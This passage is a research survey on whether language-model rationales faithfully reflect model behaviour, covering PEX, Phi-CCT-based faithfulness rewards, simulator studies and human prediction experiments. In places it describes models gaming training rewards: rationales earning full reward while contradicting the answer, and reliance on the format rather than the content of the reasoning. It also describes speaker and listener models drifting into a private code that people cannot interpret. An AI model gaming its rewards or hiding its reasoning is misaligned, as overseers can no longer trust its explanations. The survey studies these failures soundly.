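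## Can rationales be trained to match a model's behaviour without a simulator?

A reward from a simulator depends on how well the simulator interprets the rationale. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kind of explanation helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. Several training methods avoid this problem by comparing the rationale directly with the model's behaviour. Some compare it with the model's answers or probabilities. Others insert a phrase into the input, record whether the answer changes, and check whether the rationale mentions the phrase.

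### Making later answers fit the explanation

A model might explain that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then answer no when asked whether penguins can fly. A reader who trusted the explanation would have wrongly predicted a yes. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to remove such mismatches with constructed training data. They used GPT-4 to generate follow-up questions that could be answered from a question's explanation, and Claude 2 to answer them consistently with that explanation. They then trained Llama-2 13B on the results.

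They measured consistency as the share of follow-up answers that match what the explanation implies, which is the precision measure from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a paper with the same first author. A language model acted as the reader in the evaluation but gave no reward during training. Average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets the relative gain was 4.5%.

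The follow-up answers only had to agree with the explanation, even if it was false. In the study's illustration, the consistent answer is that penguins can fly. The method can therefore change the model's answers instead of its explanations. For one question about the order of two superhero films, the explanation gave the same release dates before and after training, but its consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the answers to related questions had changed. Consistency improved by about 6% on questions the model answered correctly and by only about 1% on those it got wrong.

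### PEX: does the rationale favour the predicted label?

Zhao and Daumé compare each rationale with the label it is supposed to justify. Their task is to decide whether an online review is truthful or deceptive. In one example, GPT-4 justified each label for the same hotel review, and both explanations cited the review's frequent positive language. Either explanation sounds plausible alone, but a reason that supports both labels can't explain why a model chose one over the other.

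Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency or PEX, is a log-odds ratio. Write q for the question and review, a for the predicted label, ¬a for the other label, e for the rationale and M for the model's probabilities. The basic version is:

C(e) = log [M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a)]

The score is positive if the model is more likely to write this rationale for the label it predicted than for the opposite one. But estimates of the probability of a whole passage are unreliable and depend on its length. Zhao and Daumé therefore use Bayes' rule to rearrange the formula, so that the model only has to give probabilities for labels:

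C′(e) = log [M(a | q, e) / M(¬a | q, e)] − log [M(a | q) / M(¬a | q)]

A rationale's score is the log-odds of the predicted label after the model reads the rationale, minus the log-odds before. Suppose the model initially gives "truthful" a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. A rationale that raises the probability to 0.95, or 19 to 1, scores log(19/4), about 1.56. One that lowers it to 0.60, or 1.5 to 1, scores about −0.98, even though "truthful" is still the more probable label. Zhao and Daumé call a rationale consistent if it scores above 2, which means it multiplies the odds by more than seven, and inconsistent if it scores below zero.

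The calculation resembles a simulatability gain in which the task model receives its own rationale as input. The method therefore needs no separate simulator, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and the experiments covered only tasks with two labels.

Before training on PEX, 62% of Yi-1.5's rationales, 75% of Llama-2's and 86% of Mistral's were inconsistent, although the models did the task well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 93–94% on validation reviews. The exact shares are uncertain because the ranking of rationales depended partly on the wording of the prompt. Mistral's rankings under one pair of wordings had a rank correlation of only about 0.21 to 0.33.

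To improve the rationales, the researchers sampled 80 for each training review and ranked them by PEX. They then used direct preference optimisation, as Teneggi and colleagues did for their bird descriptions, to make rationales from the top of the ranking more probable than those from the bottom. Average consistency rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The percentage gains were 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are hard to interpret for a score that can be negative. Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero, because ranking can only select from what a model already writes, and even Mistral's best sampled rationales averaged −2.1.

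PEX does not penalise label leakage. A rationale that just stated "This review is truthful" would probably score well, so a higher score could simply mean that the rationales stated the label more openly. Zhao and Daumé therefore also used the student test, which hides the rationales at test time. The table shows how well students predicted the task model's labels (F1, in per cent) after learning from 10 or 20 examples.

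| Reviews and model | Labels only | With original rationales | With PEX-trained rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotels, Llama-2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels, Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products, Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Products, Llama-2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products, Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The trained rationales beat the original ones by 1.5 to 9.7 points. Students were trained to write rationales in both conditions, so the extra task alone can't explain the difference. This is better evidence than the PEX scores, because a rationale that only repeats the label doesn't help a student.

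### From the insertion test to a correlation

PEX can show that a rationale supports the label, but not that the reasons it gives influenced the model. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests for influence by changing the input. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The classifier output "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the output became "contradiction", but the new rationale was "A man is not a tall person." The test counts this rationale as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the label.

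Atanasova and colleagues applied this test to the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared. They searched for insertions in two ways, using a trained editor and trying random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two searches found an unfaithful rationale for 31–37% of the e-SNLI pairs and 49–59% of the CoS-E questions, and no design was consistently the most faithful. A longer search would probably find more failures, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. An inserted word can act indirectly, by making the classifier rely on a different part of the input. The researchers still expect the rationale to mention the word, because adding it changed the label.

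A model can pass this test by copying the whole input into every rationale. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore argues that a rationale should mention important factors more often than unimportant ones. Its measure, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the correlation between how much an insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the rationale mentions the insertion.

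Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the measure so that it needs no probabilities. Their version, Phi-CCT, records only whether the answer changed and whether the rationale mentions the insertion. Suppose we insert a word into each of 100 inputs and get these counts:

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the word | 40 | 10 |
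| Rationale doesn't mention it | 10 | 40 |

Phi-CCT multiplies the counts on each diagonal, subtracts one product from the other, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

The original test uses only the first column and gives a score of 40 out of 50, or 80%. A model that copied every input into its explanation would score 100%, but its Phi-CCT would be no better than zero, because it would mention every word whether or not the word mattered.

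Phi-CCT also depends on how often the answer changes. If only 10 of the 100 insertions changed it, and the rationales still mentioned 80% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that didn't, φ would fall to 0.41. In practice, random insertions rarely change a model's answer, and the words that do can be surprising. When Siegel and colleagues added "greyish" to the description of a building, Qwen2.5-72B switched from "neutral" to "entailment" on whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Its rationale was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish". Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones were more faithful on all the study's measures.

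### Rewarding a rationale for mentioning what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned this measure into a reward. Write I = 1 if the inserted phrase changed the answer and M = 1 if the rationale mentions the phrase. The reward for a single rationale is:

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

A rationale is therefore rewarded if it mentions a phrase that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't. In the two-by-two table, the 80 rationales on the main diagonal would each get 1 and the other 20 would get 0. The researchers balanced the data between phrases that changed the answer and phrases that didn't, so a model that always or never mentioned the phrase would be right only half the time. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, sampling 16 rationales for each prompt and comparing their rewards.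 The prompt already contained the answer, and the reward applied only to the rationale.

One version of the training used random words, usually adjectives or adverbs. The other used opinions that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The training questions came from e-SNLI and Social IQa, a dataset about everyday social situations. StrategyQA and ComVE, a test of common sense, were held out. The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training.

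| Model and type of insertion | Familiar tasks: before | Familiar tasks: after | Held-out tasks: before | Held-out tasks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

On balanced data, a score of 0.664 means about 83% of rationales correctly included or omitted the phrase, if the two kinds of error were equally common. Only Qwen achieved the impressive 0.691 on held-out tasks, and only for opinions. The opinions come from a small set of templates, so the model could learn to recognise them in new questions. Random words have no such pattern, and training on them barely helped with held-out tasks.

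Transfer between the two types of insertion was weak. The best result was 0.178, for Llama. The paper's text attributes it to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, but its results table has the training and test data the other way round. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model might game the reward. It could copy long stretches of the prompt to make sure it mentioned the phrase, but the overlap between prompts and rationales did not rise noticeably. It could also write less to avoid mentioning phrases that hadn't affected its behaviour, and the rationales did become shorter, especially when they left the phrase out. The researchers see this as caution about false mentions, and note that shorter rationales may omit context a human overseer would need.

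The reward has another weakness, which these checks don't cover. It depends on whether the phrase appears in the rationale, regardless of how the phrase is used. In one example, a character named Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting the word "tutorially" changed the model's answer to making sure that the directions were accurate. A trained model generated a rationale that Remy would proceed "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This rationale contradicts the model's own answer and gives no indication that the word changed anything, yet it received the full reward.

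The detector can also miss a mention. In another example, the inserted word was "smilingly", and untrained Qwen explained that the second sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", but the detector recorded no mention. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from models learning to repeat the exact word.

Cheah and colleagues labelled which phrases mattered by testing the models before training. If training changed a model's answers, some of those labels became wrong. They did not measure how much the answers changed, and they acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions moving towards the old labels.

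### When explanations follow changing behaviour

Any method that trains a model on a fixed set of explanations risks those explanations becoming outdated as the model's behaviour changes. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, constructs one-word explanations that are more faithful than a model's own and trains the model on them. In *Introspective Coupling*, however, models' explanations kept up with changes in their behaviour, which suggests the risk may be smaller.

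The models in this study answered a fixed-form question about whether removing a cue from the prompt would change their answer and, if so, to what. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, such as "Hint: A". If training made it ignore a hint that it used to follow, it could either repeat the outdated label, which said that removing the hint would change its answer, or correctly report that it would not.

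The training loss has two parts:

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ·E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term is low when the model answers question q with the fixed explanation e. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's ordinary answers have moved from those of the original model, p₀. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises this change.

With this penalty, explanations on the hint questions matched the model's current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two differed, the explanations followed the current behaviour 79% of the time. They did so 82% of the time for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% of the time for refusals, where the cue described the user's role. An untrained model with a few examples in its prompt gave the right explanation 14–18% of the time.

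To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on labels for that behaviour. The copy explained the first model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the first model explaining itself. The researchers also copied internal activity from one prompt into another. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. This suggests that the model had begun to use some of the same computation for both.

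The effect held only under certain conditions:

- **Limited change in behaviour.** Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. A λ of about 0.005 was enough to reverse this.
- **Labels that mostly fit the current model.** In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the labels at every step to control how many were correct. The effect appeared when at least 70% were correct and disappeared at 60%.
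- **Enough trainable capacity.** When the researchers trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the whole network, the effect appeared only at rank 96 or above. The rank sets the size of those matrices.
- **A high enough learning rate.** The effect was absent at the lowest rate tested and grew at higher ones, even though the model's behaviour then moved further from the labels.

These conditions partly conflict. The learning-rate result counts against the idea that agreement with the labels is what matters, as the paper acknowledges. In another experiment, Qwen was trained on labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still followed its own behaviour, although the share that matched fell from 88% to 69%. The 70% threshold may therefore apply only to the experiment that produced it, which used random wrong labels and a higher learning rate.

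The model could also explain new behaviour. The researchers taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. It then correctly described how removing a hint would affect its answer for 90.5% of those questions, while a model without the extra training predicted these effects only at chance level.

This is encouraging for methods that reuse old labels, including the reward used by Cheah and colleagues. But they didn't measure changes in behaviour, so it's unclear whether the same conditions held in their study. The explanations in *Introspective Coupling* are also short answers about a cue that the question identifies. To write a free-text rationale, a model has to pick out the influential feature itself, which was the harder task for Karvonen and colleagues' models.

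### A behavioural reward that did not work

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a different relation between reasoning and behaviour. Their task model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases. The model reasons in writing before it decides, and the reward is:

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3·dep)

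The term dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after only part of it, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision gets a reward of 1, or 1.3 if dep is 1. The bonus was meant to make the model rely on the reasoning it wrote.

Training with the bonus did not make the model rely more on the content of its reasoning. Mendi and Bent measured this reliance by comparing two interventions. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points shows that the first half of the reasoning had some influence beyond its length. After training with the bonus, the difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs, all below the starting value. Training for accuracy alone gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. The results varied more between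 runs than between the two rewards, so comparing single runs could easily have suggested an effect.

Mendi and Bent attribute this to the bonus rewarding reliance on the format of the reasoning. Without any reasoning, the untrained model chose to speak almost every time, so disrupting its reasoning could push it towards speaking, regardless of what the text said. The model could earn the bonus as long as its decision depended on having a complete passage of reasoning, even if the content made no difference. A reward that subtracted the effect of neutral filler would have matched the goal better.

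That flaw may account for much of the contrast with Cheah and colleagues, whose reward checked one specific phrase against its measured effect and penalised mentions of phrases that had no effect. Their data were also balanced between phrases that had an effect and phrases that did not. In *Why2Speak*, the decisions sampled in a group were often identical, which gives GRPO no training signal. Mendi and Bent reduced the share of such groups from about 15 in 16 to 3 in 16 in a separate run, but decisions did not improve, so the missing signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

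The two rewards also required different things of the model. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where a rationale accurately describes what influenced a decision, from causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the written reasoning. A model can earn Cheah and colleagues' reward by adding a phrase to a rationale after it has answered, but it would have to change how it reaches its decisions to meet the aim of *Why2Speak*, which is probably harder to train. No experiment has tried both rewards on the same task, so the relative importance of the reward's design, the data and the goal is unknown.

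## Do model simulators show what people would understand?

Researchers mostly use models as simulators because training needs far more predictions than people can supply. Every rationale the explainer tries needs at least one prediction, and a training run can involve many thousands of them. Hase and Bansal paid students $15 an hour and collected 2,166 responses. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

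*ConSim* cites evidence that conclusions from model simulators tend to agree with conclusions from people, but it treats simulators as an approximation that can't replace human studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on the approximation more heavily. It uses a trained simulator's score to estimate how useful explanations are to people, on the grounds that earlier studies established a positive correlation.

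The results in earlier sections only weakly support that assumption. Item-level LAS scores from a model and from human experts correlated at 0.29, and the word messages that Treviso and Martins trained on SNLI helped a model but made people less accurate.

A model simulator can mislead researchers by predicting the answer without using the rationale. It can also learn to interpret the rationale differently from the way people do.

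### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues studied the first problem by repeating the *ConSim* experiments with more datasets and more kinds of explanation. The simulator reads a description of the task, then 20 texts with the task model's labels and, in some conditions, explanations of those labels. It then predicts the task model's labels for 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The task model had mislabelled half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5 on average.

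On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had seen only the task description and the names of the classes. Even a simulator that matches all of the task model's correct labels has to match at least 40% of its errors to score 0.7. These simulators had no information about the task model, so they were evidently making some of the same mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are ambiguous to both. On IMDB film reviews, where the simulators nearly always gave the correct label, they matched the task model only 45–53% of the time.

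Adding explanations changed the simulators' scores little. Descriptions of features inside the task model generally raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4). Free-text rationales did not reliably raise scores for any of these three, and they lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

The quality of an explanation also made little difference. One task model sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method described a feature that counted in favour of "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another described a feature that counted against "dentist" with "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Telling the simulator to "reproduce the classifier's output, even when you would otherwise disagree" generally lowered the scores.

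Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. This is a particular concern for the rationales, which came from a separate model with only 2 billion parameters.

*ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop simulators from solving the task themselves. The simulator then has to learn from the examples and explanations what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested this with an "explanation" that only names the class, for example by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It reveals nothing about how the task model decides, but it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method in the comparison and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

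Hiding the class names therefore replaces one shortcut with another, which is a form of label leakage. The comparison covered descriptions of internal features, not free-text rationales, but a rationale that mentions operations and scalpels would reveal what Class_0 means just as easily. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms would reveal the same information.

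Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling errors, including a label-leakage baseline, and using several simulators and enough random seeds. They also recommend stronger simulators and new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge. They advise researchers to report effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger simulators might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

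In training, the simulator usually has the rationale in its context when it makes a prediction, so the rationale may be harder to ignore than in this test. If the simulator does ignore it, the main problem is wasted training, since methods such as GRPO learn nothing from equal rewards.

### Pragmatic drift

A more serious problem is that the simulator's accuracy can rise during training without people understanding the messages any better. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied this in a game. A speaker model sees two cartoon scenes and writes a sentence about one of them. A listener sees both scenes and uses the sentence to pick the right one. Ideally the listener would have been a person throughout, but the researchers used a model during training and people in the final tests.

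The table shows the percentage of times listeners picked the right scene when the two scenes were similar. Random guessing would give 50%.

| How the speaker produced its messages | Model listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Invented its own code | 98 | 50 |
| Learned to write captions and play the game at the same time | 94 | 71 |
| Learned to choose among sentences from a fixed caption writer | 92 | 81 |
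| Chose among the same kind of sentences by predicting the listener's choice | 83 | 86 |
| Wrote ordinary captions, with no training in the game | 77 | 78 |

The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. Some of the trained speakers also produced visibly bad language, such as "it is camping camping", or changed the meaning of words, using "tree" for the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues identified another problem, which they call pragmatic drift, where a person interprets a message differently from the way the speaker relies on. This can happen even when the sentence is fluent and accurate.

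To isolate this effect, they allowed the speaker to send only captions that people had written for the correct scene. Every message was therefore good English and true of the picture. They then let training change more and more of the two models:

| Parts that learned from the game's reward | Model listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88 | 92 |
| The choice of caption and the speaker's vision | 92 | 90 |
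| The choice of caption and both models' vision | 96 | 88 |

People got worse at picking the right scene as the model listener got better at it. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the model listener picked the right one. The two models had apparently come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a difference in the brightness of the images.

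The same thing could happen with free-text rationales. An explainer might start its sentences with "A person" when the label is contradiction and "The person" when it is neutral. A simulator trained alongside the explainer could then predict the label from the first word, even if the rationales were fluent, true and relevant. Measures of grammar or factual accuracy would not detect this code.

One remedy is to train the listener on human captions beforehand and keep it fixed while the speaker learns. Lazaridou and colleagues found that success with such a listener predicted success with people. When the fixed listener provided the reward, people's accuracy rose from 81% to 86% with one speaker and from 69% to 75% with another, but fell from 71% to 68% with a third. The first speaker still did seven points better with the fixed listener (93%) than with people. A fixed listener can't develop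 a private code with the speaker, but the speaker can still learn which sentences happen to work on that listener.

### The same test with people and models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave people and model simulators a similar task, using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered no and explained that the objects differ in shape and weight. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the right size, shape and weight. The simulator had to predict the model's answer to the follow-up, first without the explanation and then with it.

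The human part of the study had 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. They worked on 50 of GPT-4's questions, each with seven follow-ups written in different ways. The instructions stressed guessing the model's answer rather than giving their own, and the volunteers had to choose yes or no even if unsure. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, with 100 questions in each row except the last.

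| How the follow-up question was made | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| An "if" clause changes an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Supporting facts added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or broader term | 76 | 80 |
| Word such as "all" or "some" made stronger or weaker | 82 | 84 |
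| All questions | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The overall gain of two points is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, and the paper reports no significance test. People's confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Everyone did the version without explanations first, so familiarity with the task may account for some of both increases. Even so, the explanations seem to have made people feel that they understood the model much better than they actually did.

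The participants' written comments suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation never mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail misled people. One participant correctly predicted the model's answer to a question about how dangerous police work is, then switched to the wrong answer after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

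Explanations appeared to help the model simulators far more. Average accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker simulator, and by about 15 points for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. It made little difference whether the explained model wrote its explanation before or after its answer.

However, these gains aren't comparable with the human result, because the model simulators could decline to guess and the study counted this as wrong. The next table gives the results, in per cent, when GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the follow-up questions.

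| Simulator and condition | Questions answered | Correct when it answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, without explanation | 56.6 | 84.3 | 47.6 |
| Weaker, with explanation | 91.4 | 88.2 | 80.7 |
| Stronger, without explanation | 76.8 | 86.0 | 66.0 |
| Stronger, with explanation | 91.9 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

Most of the simulators' improvement came from answering more often. If they had picked yes or no at random whenever they declined to answer, the weaker one's gain would have fallen from 33 points to about 16, and the stronger one's from 15 to about 7. Those gains are still larger than the human ones, but by much less than the headline figures.

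The model simulators also weren't good predictors of individual human responses. Random guessing would match people's yes-or-no predictions half the time. The weaker simulator matched 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, and the stronger one averaged about 57% in both conditions.

The study also measured anchoring, which is the tendency to predict that the model will repeat its original answer. Explanations generally reduced it. The reduction was largest, at 20 to 30 percentage points for both simulators, when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. With the other kinds of follow-up, the reduction was usually under 10 points.

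The paper treats this as a correction, but the right prediction depends on what the model does next, and a model that was wrong once may well be wrong again. Reduced anchoring does show that the simulators responded to the explanations, unlike many of the simulators that Poché and colleagues tested, but it doesn't show that people would respond the same way. In their later study of rationales and feature attributions, Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely language models' predictions match human understanding.

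### Earlier evidence from people

The small human gain is in line with older results. In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict a model's output. They used five methods, none of which produced free-text rationales, to explain predictions about film reviews and predictions of income from a table of personal data.

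They used two tests. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. After studying the same examples again with explanations, they repeated the predictions. In counterfactual simulation, students predicted the model's output on edited inputs, first without explanations and then with them.

Only two results were statistically significant:

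- LIME, which lists the most influential features with weights, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (with a margin of error of 8.8), from an average of about 71%.
- A method that shows the most similar example the model has learned raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (with a margin of 8.6), from an average of about 63%.

The researchers made 20 such comparisons, so about one could be expected to reach significance by chance. No method clearly helped on film reviews, where the largest gain was 3.8 points with a margin of error of 11. Combining several kinds of explanation did not clearly help either, although students gave the combination some of the highest ratings.

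An explanation can help people predict the model's label for an edited review when the words it cites are still there. The model had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited review was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which both remained in the edit, so a reader could infer that the label would stay positive. After people saw LIME's explanation or the similar example, five of six responses were right, compared with three of six before. In another review, a method gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason for a positive label. The edit replaced that word, so the explanation no longer applied.

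In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students could not look back at the examples while making predictions, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. A language model has all the examples in its prompt, so an explanation method that relies on many examples may suit a model simulator better than a person.

### Predicting the model and doing the task

Helping a person predict a model's answers is different from helping them answer correctly, and the two aims conflict whenever the model is wrong, as with the hooded men. Suppose a model answers 67% of questions correctly and its rationales always reveal its answer. A person who follows the rationales will predict the model perfectly but get only 67% of the questions right. Someone who could have got 80% right alone would do worse with the rationales, unless the rationales also helped them notice the model's mistakes.

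*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied the second kind of help. Crowd workers answered a question, read a model's rationale and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer of five workers and called a rationale useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. They called it not useful if the second answer was wrong, whether the first had been right or wrong. If both answers were right, they called the result unsure, because the workers may not have needed help.

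One useful rationale was written for the question of whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dated the start of that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth to 1888. The workers correctly concluded that he could have read them. Another question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer was no, but the rationale described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with him. This rationale was not useful for answering the question, but if the model had answered yes, the rationale would have made that output easy to predict.

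Across three models, only 17.8% of the rationales for StrategyQA were useful and 35.0% were not. On a set of science questions, 15.3% were useful and 54.9% were not. T5-Large was the most accurate model on StrategyQA, but it also had the largest share of rationales that were not useful.

Joshi and colleagues then tried to train T5-Large to write more useful rationales. They had found that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, such as a paraphrase or a question that needs similar reasoning. Their reward, GEN-U, replaced the people with two small language models, one of which saw the rationale. Each related question scores as follows:

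- 1 if the answer is right with the rationale and wrong without it
- 0 if the answer is right both times
- −1 if the answer is wrong with the rationale

The rationale's overall score is the most common value. Training used reward markers, as in MARIO. The table shows the StrategyQA results in per cent, with GPT-3 for comparison.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
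| T5-Large before training | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
| T5-Large after training | 65.1 | 17.0 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |

On the roughly 460 test questions, the gain is about nine more useful rationales and 18 fewer that were not useful. The paper reports no significance test for these changes, and the model became slightly less accurate. GEN-U was a weak substitute for people. On a scale from 0 to 1, its association with how useful people found the rationales was 0.23, much better than the 0.04 for whether the model had answered correctly. Joshi and colleagues used GEN-U because their training method needs more scores than people could provide, and they expect a more accurate substitute to give larger gains.

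GEN-U, like MARIO's consistency reward, uses the correct answers rather than the task model's own, so it doesn't measure simulatability. The same distinction matters in human studies. For example, people's classification accuracy improved in the OPeX study, but that is evidence about predicting the model only if the target labels were the model's own.

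## Does a rationale that predicts the output show how the model decided?

A rationale can help people or models predict a classifier's output and still give the wrong reason for it. Some researchers treat predictive value as the best available measure of faithfulness, while others regard it as a separate property. The disagreement persists partly because nobody has a complete account of a large network's computation to check a rationale against. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the lack of such an account as its reason for measuring faithfulness by normalised simulatability gain (NSG).

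### Why a faithful rationale should predict

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their example, a language model gives different heart disease assessments for two patients who differ only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer should therefore say that age mattered, which would let a reader anticipate the second answer. The paper compares rationales to the simple models that methods such as LIME fit to imitate a complicated model near a given input. Researchers judge these simple models by how well they imitate the complicated one, and a rationale serves the same purpose in words.

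If a rationale gives the model's real criteria and the simulator can apply them, the simulator's predictions should improve. When they don't, there is reason to doubt the rationale, as with GPT-5.2's reversal on the driving dilemma. But predictions can also fail to improve because the model's answers vary randomly or because the simulator lacks relevant knowledge.

The rationale may also be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a few sentences can't describe all of a network's computation, which is spread over many components. A rationale that names one real cause and omits another will mislead a simulator when the omitted cause changes. The failed prediction shows that the rationale was inadequate for that input, but not that its claims were false.

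### One rationale for two different models

A rationale can predict a model's output perfectly and still be wrong about how the model decided. Suppose two models decide loan applications. Model A rejects anyone who earns under $30,000, and Model B rejects anyone who lives in the North district.

| Applicant | Income | District | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | $22,000 | North | reject | reject |
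| Tested | $27,000 | North | reject | reject |
| Tested | $41,000 | South | approve | approve |
| Tested | $58,000 | South | approve | approve |
| Not tested | $45,000 | North | approve | reject |

Both models come with the rationale "Applicants who earn under $30,000 are rejected." If a simulator would get two of the four tested decisions right without it, the rationale raises the simulator's accuracy from 50% to 100%. That is an NSG of 100% for both models, even though the rationale is true only of Model A.

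A defender of simulatability can reply that the test was too narrow, since the fifth applicant would expose the difference between the two mechanisms. This is a good reply whenever the mechanisms give different outputs for some applicant, but a tester has to suspect that the district matters before looking for a well-paid applicant from the North.

Two different mechanisms can give the same output for every input. For example, one program might check whether 471 is divisible by 3 by dividing it, while another adds its digits and checks whether the sum, 12, is divisible by 3. Both methods give the right answer for every whole number. A rationale about adding digits would therefore let a reader predict either program's output perfectly, even though only one of them adds digits. Because testing outputs cannot show which method a program used, a claim about its method needs evidence from inside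 the program.

### What caused the decision and what readers assume

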